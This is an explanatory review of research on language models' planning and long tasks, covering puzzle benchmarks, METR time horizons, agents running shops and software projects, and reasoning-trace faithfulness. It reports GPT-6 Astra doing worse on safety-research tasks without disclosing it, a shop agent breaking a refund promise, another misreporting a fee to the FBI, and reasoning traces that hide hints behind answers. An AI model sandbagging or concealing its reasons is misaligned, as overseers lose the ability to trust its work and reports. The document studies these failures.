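In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude solved nearly every puzzle with five disks but almost none with eight or more, and the other models' accuracy collapsed in a similar way. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they were mostly well below their length limits. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

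In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before this point, but argued that models were cutting their answers short, as some of them wrote in their output. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, although there were few trials.

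Lawsen also found that some of the other puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the study counted every such case as a failure by the model.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks the first error came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space. They also tested whether randomness in how models choose tokens caused the failures. Without that randomness, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

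Length limits therefore explain only the failures on the largest puzzles. But the failures on smaller ones do not show a lack of foresight, because a player can solve the Tower of Hanoi without looking ahead by following a simple rule. On every odd-numbered move, the player shifts the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three pegs. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Lawsen's test is also weak evidence of planning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall.

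Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had the right plan, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong. An example in *BeyondBench* (2025) fits this reading. A small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves with seven disks, then tried to put the fifth-smallest disk on the third-smallest. It continued with dozens of invalid moves and finally stated that all the disks had reached their destination. It seems to have lost track of where the disks were.

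*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on ten disks labelled in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the researchers asked for more moves, in the pattern expected if small random errors build up. The shrinking reasoning traces are harder to explain this way. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that models reason less about a problem when it seems likely to be beyond them.

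The River Crossing results are stronger evidence of a planning problem. Claude could not solve the puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically went wrong after about four. Output limits or a slow build-up of errors cannot easily explain this. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, the models' success on the Tower of Hanoi was partly due to familiarity.

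The Apple study's thresholds apply to models from early 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and still found that accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size. But newer models can complete much longer sequences. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for operating a lift, longer than the solution for ten disks.

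### How small errors add up

A small, constant error rate can produce a sudden collapse in this puzzle, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's method has broken down. Utsho and colleagues treat it as evidence of a breakdown when they propose that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually and pattern matching abruptly. The table shows the chance of a faultless solution at three levels of accuracy, if errors are independent and the model never corrects them.

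| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes one mistake per hundred moves would usually solve the puzzle with five disks and rarely with eight, which is roughly how Claude performed.

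The same assumptions give a formula for the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with probability *s*. With an accuracy of *p* per step, setting the chance of *H* faultless steps equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives:

*pᴴ* = *s*, so *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a 50% chance of success, we divide ln(0.5), about −0.693, by the logarithm of the accuracy per step. Dividing by ln(0.99), about −0.01005, gives the 69 steps mentioned earlier for 99% accuracy, and dividing by ln(0.999), about −0.0010005, gives the 693 for 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Requiring an 80% chance of success reduces the two lengths to 22 and 223 steps.

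Sinha and colleagues conclude from this formula that a model whose accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% can complete tasks ten times as long, even though its progress on short tests may seem to be slowing. This may help explain why time horizons have risen so fast.

In late 2026, small differences in reliability still become large ones over long tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divided long command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, 47% of Claude's runs had no failures, compared with 16% of GLM's.

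In practice, errors are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues showed this with their running-total task, in which the list of words serves as a ready-made plan. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect at first, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Its accuracy on each turn also fell.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers that the models received. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on the first turn, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The largest models almost overcame this. But when the record contained wrong answers, even the largest models made more mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may treat its own errors as a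 pattern to continue. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show this effect, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring back to their previous answers.

The formula overestimates the chance of success for a model that self-conditions if *p* is measured on its first few steps. It underestimates that chance on tasks where a model can notice and correct its mistakes. Steps may also vary in difficulty, so that one hard step causes more failures than hundreds of easy ones.

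With written reasoning, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, far more than other models. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, Grok 4 completed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, all with at least 80% accuracy. All four models now have successors, so these figures are not a current limit. GPT-5's steps also may not have formed one long chain in which each step depended on the last. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory work on parts of the sum in parallel, because the order of additions doesn't matter, unlike the order of cup swaps.

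### A million moves without a mistake

In late 2025, a team led from Cognizant AI Lab used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Even with 99.9% accuracy per move, the model would have had practically no chance of solving the whole puzzle in one go.

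Their system, MAKER, called the model separately for each move. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting arrangement, which the software passed to the next call. Each call began without a long record of earlier work, so self-conditioning had little opportunity to develop.

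The software also asked for several answers to each step and chose among them by vote. It threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the right answer comes up with probability *p*, the only alternative is a single wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes. The right answer then wins with this probability:

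1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

If *p* is 99.9% and *k* is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is about 99.9%. If *p* is only 99%, that chance falls to about one in three.

Voting helps only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. During the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, which suggests a few steps were much harder than the rest.

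Meyerson and colleagues say that they deliberately tested execution rather than insight. They supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the task. Each call to the model needed only the current arrangement and the last move, so no part of the system had to consider what would happen ten moves later. The result shows that an unreliable model can carry out a very long procedure reliably inside a well-designed system, but it is not evidence of planning ahead. Since the method worked with a modest model, a more accurate one would mainly reduce the number of votes required.

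### Sliding tiles

The 8-puzzle requires more foresight. Eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a 3-by-3 board, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest take 31 moves. A player often has to move a tile away from its proper place to let another one past, so the best move may seem to undo progress.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 of these puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The models could not write or run code. Their prompts contained the rules alone, the rules with three worked examples, or examples that demonstrated a simple search. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22% with ordinary examples and 30% with the search examples. GPT-5-mini never solved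 more than 8%, Gemini solved one puzzle, and Llama solved none.

The models often made invalid moves, such as trying to slide a tile that was not next to the gap. Schepanowski and Ling then let them try again up to three times from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking reached a 68% success rate when it also received an explanation of its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. Its successful runs took 24 minutes on average and used about 49 moves where 21 would have been enough.

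The researchers next gave the models a list of legal moves and asked them to choose one at a time, to separate planning from knowing the rules. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it reached the 50-move limit, averaging about 47 valid moves but only six moves of progress.

Schepanowski and Ling see this as a failure of planning, but the test also made planning harder. Each request showed only the current position, the legal moves and the previous move, so a model had no record of a longer plan or of the positions it had already visited. MAKER also worked one move at a time, but its prompt contained everything its strategy needed to determine the next move. In the 8-puzzle, a model would have to make a new plan at every move and happen to choose plans that fit together. The scores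 for complete solutions are therefore better evidence of what these models could plan.

The strongest models have since improved greatly. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026) moved to a 4-by-4 board, sometimes with blocked squares, and asked for a complete solution in one response without tools. Each model had three attempts at each of 320 puzzles, whose shortest solutions took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves.

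| Model | Solved | Legal moves, but goal not reached | Illegal move | Solved in the fewest moves | Average extra moves when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 14.1% | 1.8% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 14.8% | 1.7% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 35.2% | 4.8% | 0% | 19.1 |
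| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 40.5% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The weaker models rarely broke the rules. Most of their failures were sequences of legal moves that didn't reach the goal, so they had more trouble finding a route than knowing which moves were possible. When they succeeded, Luna and Haiku wasted fewer moves than Sonnet and Sol, partly because the puzzles they solved were mostly the shorter ones.

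OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 also solved every puzzle in a harder set that needed at least 50 or 60 moves. Although they were told to find the shortest solution, they averaged between 71 and 99 extra moves, so they could reliably find a route to a distant goal but not an efficient one.

These puzzles were also easier than ordinary sliding puzzles because no solution required temporarily moving a tile away from its proper place, which is where foresight matters most in the 8-puzzle. Cheng and Ling chose only boards that a player can solve by moving a tile closer to its place every time, so that they could be certain of the shortest solution. A perfect score on these boards therefore does not show that the same models would solve every 8-puzzle, or how many continuations a model compared before choosing a move. Researchers have tried to estimate that number from games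 of four-in-a-row.

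## Long tasks timed against people, and agents observed at work

Long jobs in software, business or research are usually messier than puzzles. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on long tasks that skilled people have also been timed doing. Companies and hobbyists have had models run shops, play games and work on software projects for days or months, and have recorded what happened.

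### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon to express a model's abilities in human terms. No existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and placed them all on a scale of how long they take a person, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest tasks take about a second and the hardest at least eight hours.

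Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. One task is to write code, from a 3,000-word specification, that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any of them twice. According to Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to do this.

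METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times tasks against people. METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

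METR then connects a model to a harness that gives it tools, and runs it six times on each task. Staff look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating, and check that it had enough tokens to finish. Finally, they fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success *P* from the logarithm of human time:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is 50%.

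Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.7 × 2 = −1.4. Since e^(−1.4) is about 0.25, the chance of success is 1 / 1.25, or about 80%. The same calculation gives the chance of success for tasks of other lengths.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
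| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person little more than a minute. That helps explain why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on.

Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came mainly from small errors building up at a steady rate, its success rates on these tasks would have been similar. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than length.

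### From under an hour to more than a day

In March 2025 the best model METR tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The table shows some later results. METR changed its tasks twice in this period, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

| Reported | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
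| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours |

As horizons grew, METR began to run out of hard tasks, and in January it acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). With so few failures, the curve's position becomes uncertain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

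On November 20, 2026, METR published results on new and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January task set, had estimated the same yearly rate and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

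Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing a test is closer to planning than scoring an argument is, because the designer has to anticipate what the results could show before anyone has run the test. But the models could also have designed poor tests because they didn't know what METR's researchers wanted to learn. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

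### What success on a long task implies about planning

METR says that a 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model works alone, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

METR also doesn't count many small, separate jobs as one long task. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. By this rule, a chain of steps that depend on one another can be a long task, but sending a new address to thirty organisations is not.

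But steps can depend on one another without anyone having to foresee them. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This takes memory and persistence. A programmer cannot plan for the problems, and mostly does not need to, because running the program reveals the next one.

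A model could also complete the payment task with or without planning ahead. It might write code for a single currency, run it, notice that two records of a payment made around midnight do not match, fix that, and go on to the next rule. Or it might think about time zones before writing anything and store dates in a way that avoids the problem. Both approaches might earn full marks. METR notes that agents often write code in one go where people work by trial and error. This could mean that the agents work out the design beforehand or that they have seen many similar programs.

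Most of METR's tasks also leave room for trial and error. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that few of them penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource, and that the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. A long time horizon is therefore better evidence of sustained, coherent work than of foresight. METR could test foresight more directly by giving models the same tasks but letting them run their code only once.

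### Disputes over the tasks and the people

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart of rising horizons provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. Bloom and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test. In the original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. But Bloom and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar rate on both halves.

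Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Most of the longer tasks in the original set came from a collection called HCAST, which groups similar tasks into families. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families METR used. Of those, eleven had solutions publicly available online, and ten more had public tasks without public solutions. A single adjustment can't correct for the problem because it affects only some tasks.

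Witkin's most serious objection concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited about 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and recorded around three successful times per task. It also paid them by the hour, so working slowly earned them more. Witkin mentions the bonuses for speed but gives them little weight. On a task that took people four hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would make $80 more by working an extra hour, but would get a $320 bonus for being the fastest. Contractors therefore had reason to hurry if they had a good chance of being fastest, but not if they had fallen behind.

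METR concedes that the human times it recorded are probably longer than a working expert would need, because its contractors lacked context. This supports Witkin's view that the horizons are too high as a guide to ordinary work. But if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would stay the same.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking people's failed attempts into account made models look stronger, raising their horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its better engineers, a possible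 bias that remains untested.

Even an accurate doubling time does not describe steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

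Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. He also argues that much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters and harnesses. If so, the network itself may plan no further ahead than before.

### Models in charge of a shop

Running a shop tests whether a model can keep to a goal when no single step is difficult. In 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending machine business called Vending-Bench. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and must find suppliers, order stock, wait for deliveries and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, though it lost money in its worst run. The one person who tried it made about $840.

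In one run the model treated an order as delivered because the delivery date had come. When it could not stock the machine, it decided to close the business, and it later reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up. The model based its next steps on a mistaken account of the current situation, much like the models that lost track of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

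Later models rarely lost track of the task in this way. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a version of the test that lasts a simulated year. It was instructed to do whatever it took to make money. It promised one customer a refund, then decided not to pay it because every dollar counted. The model kept to its goal but gave too little weight to anything else.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, under the name Claudius. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers and change prices, while people did the physical work. It found unusual products on request, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they cost and turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth $15.

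Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Claudius could produce a sensible plan when someone raised the problem, but unlike a plan in Bratman's sense, it did not settle what Claudius would do.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better records of its stock and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. It also added a second agent as manager. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the procedures and less to the manager, which approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

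The model, the tools and the procedures all changed between the two phases, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The customers were AI company employees who enjoyed talking the shopkeeper into bad deals, so an ordinary shop might have been easier to run. Researchers can find out what can go wrong by running a single shop, but to learn how often or why, they would have to run many that differed in only one respect.

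### Long projects in public

Some agents have pursued a goal for weeks. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the video game Pokémon Blue on a public stream run by an independent engineer, Joel Zhang. The first complete run took 813 hours. The software connecting the model to the game regularly summarised what had happened and kept a list of current goals, which the model read before its next move.

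This memory kept Gemini on course, but it could also preserve mistakes. Gemini once spent hours looking for a drink called tea, which exists only in a later remake of the game. According to Google's technical report, once a false statement gets into the summary or the goals, the model may keep pursuing something impossible for a long time. An observer who judged only by persistence would have rated this search highly. Zhang also changed the harness during the first run, and a second run with the finished harness took about half as long.

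In April 2025, the nonprofit Sage gave four agents their own computers and a shared chat, and asked them to raise money for charity. The agents raised about $2,000 in 30 days. One of them, GPT-4o, repeatedly paused itself for no good reason. Viewers used the chat too, sometimes helping the agents and sometimes distracting them, so the total does not measure what the agents could have raised alone.

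Agents have produced more impressive results on software projects. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code, producing a compiler that could compile the Linux operating system. A team of people might well need months for such a project.

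No agent was in charge. Each agent usually chose the next most obvious problem, worked on it until the tests passed, and chose another. Carlini put much of his effort into the tests, because the agents would otherwise have solved the wrong problem. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had an existing compiler compile most of the files, so that each agent could look for errors in different ones. The agents did most of the work by following feedback, and a person divided up the problem when feedback was not enough.

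A month earlier the software company Cursor had tried something similar, using agents to build a web browser. At first all the agents had equal status, and they avoided the difficult parts in favour of small, safe changes. Cursor then made some agents planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and others workers, which carried out those tasks. The system ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code, though the browser was far from a finished product. This is some evidence that large projects benefit from explicit planning. But Cursor did not publish a controlled comparison, and a clear division of responsibility might have helped even if the agents were no better at thinking ahead.

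Companies and researchers also choose which projects to publicise, and may never write about one that failed in its second week. These cases therefore show that agents can sometimes work on one goal for weeks, but not how often an agent with the same goal would succeed.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Data from everyday use are less selective because they also include failures. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users asked Codex, the company's coding agent, for something that would take a person over an hour. The figure counts requests, whether or not Codex completed them. To find out how often agents succeed, OpenAI studied its own research staff.

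OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would take a person and to judge whether the agent had completed it. The success rate rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. A researcher may step in because the agent has made a mistake, or because the first results have changed what the researcher wants. In the second case, the researcher revises the plan and the agent only has to follow it.

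OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, measured the share of tasks that agents completed without such help. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved, so the figures do not measure the models alone. Success also varied widely by type of work.

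| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Monitoring a training run can go on for days, but each check is short and the agent always knows what to look for. Building an environment for other models requires more choices whose consequences appear later. The pattern fits the idea that agents stick to a goal more easily than they look ahead, although the tasks differ in many other ways. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI found that agents still struggled with planning experiments and research judgement, and that work that looked finished could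 contain serious mistakes.

The September report also classified the text that agents produced, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share. That category covers decisions about what research to pursue, while working out how to organise a program would count as coding. The small share therefore suggests that people chose most of the goals themselves, but it doesn't show that the agents hardly planned. Research staff likewise told OpenAI that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people, though one said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

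Google's data are more limited. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Agents had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google's agents are helping to translate programs of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ into Rust. This is a large job, but the old program already specifies what the new one must do, so the agents have less to decide than the line count suggests.

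In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' data to argue that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

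The gap is real, but its size depends on the success rate chosen. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures would reach 50% at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The two sources also measure different things. METR writes clear instructions and times people who are new to a project, while a researcher's request may be vague, depend on knowledge the agent lacks, or turn out to be impossible. An agent can fail at such a request because it misunderstands the goal, even if it would have planned well for the right one.

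In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it often goes beyond its task. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on other users' reports. If it is right, the model's weakness is in choosing and keeping the intended goal, which a time horizon measured on clearly specified tasks would not detect.

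Scores can also understate what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% in matching tasks presented as capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks.

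## Written reasoning: does it drive the answer?

If a model underperforms without disclosing it, as GPT-6 Astra did, an investigator will want to read its written reasoning, the nearest thing a language model has to a readable inner monologue. But the model may have reached its answer some other way and produced the reasoning text alongside it.

Suppose the woman who is moving to another city writes two pages comparing two flats and then takes the second. The comparison may have led her to that choice, or she may have chosen the flat when she saw the garden and written the pages to justify it. The pages could look the same either way. A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but that order doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer, because the answer may already be certain when the writing starts. Researchers call the reasoning post hoc in that case.

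A trace is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. This is separate from whether the trace causes the answer, because a trace might determine the answer and still leave out something that shaped the trace itself. Researchers use three main tests: planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it, cutting or corrupting the trace to see whether the answer changes, and replacing the trace with meaningless filler to see how well the model does.

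### Planting a hint

If the right answer to every worked multiple-choice example in a prompt is (A), and a model then picks (A) more often on new questions, the pattern has influenced it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biasing features in examples and found that models wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains what follows from this. When the researchers compared similar questions that differed in the biasing feature, the feature affected the answers but none of the written reasoning mentioned it, so the stated reasons cannot have been the whole cause of the answers.

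Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. These models also often failed to mention hints they had relied on, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). The share of traces that mentioned the hint was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of cases the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user. In 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither place, and in 0.5% only in the answer. The reasoning therefore mentioned the hint about 88% of the time, far more often than in many of the 2025 tests. The models and hints differed, so the higher rate does not show that reasoning has become more faithful.

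*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. That is a fair point about the word "unfaithful". But in these tests the hint is often the reason the model chose its answer, so a reader who relies on the trace will still misunderstand why the model chose it.

### Clues that require written reasoning

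The usual hints are also easy to use. If a prompt includes a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is (A), a model can use it in a single forward pass without needing to write about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether reasoning traces become more informative when the hints are harder to use.

METR used difficult mathematics questions whose answers were whole numbers, so that guessing would rarely work, and kept those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It then added one of 131 clues. In one clue, two colleagues email about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats three inches of a piece of pasta and eight inches remain. Adding four to the pasta's original length gives 15, the answer to the mathematics question. METR also measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing anything, to find which clues that model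 needed written reasoning to solve.

Among 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in earlier studies, because a trace could pass by showing every major step even if it misstated where the numbers came from. In METR's example, a trace attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, and later adds 7. The stricter standard requires the trace to mention the clue, and models did not meet it reliably even when the clues were hard.

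METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. So the traces contained a lot of information about what the models were doing, even when they were not an honest account of it.

The setting was somewhat artificial. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make it use them. That prompt may also have made the model more likely to mention them. Still, the result fits the theory that a model has to write down intermediate results when a problem needs too many sequential steps for one pass. A trace for a difficult planning problem is therefore more likely to contain reasoning that the answer depends on than a trace for an easy question.

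### Cutting and corrupting the text

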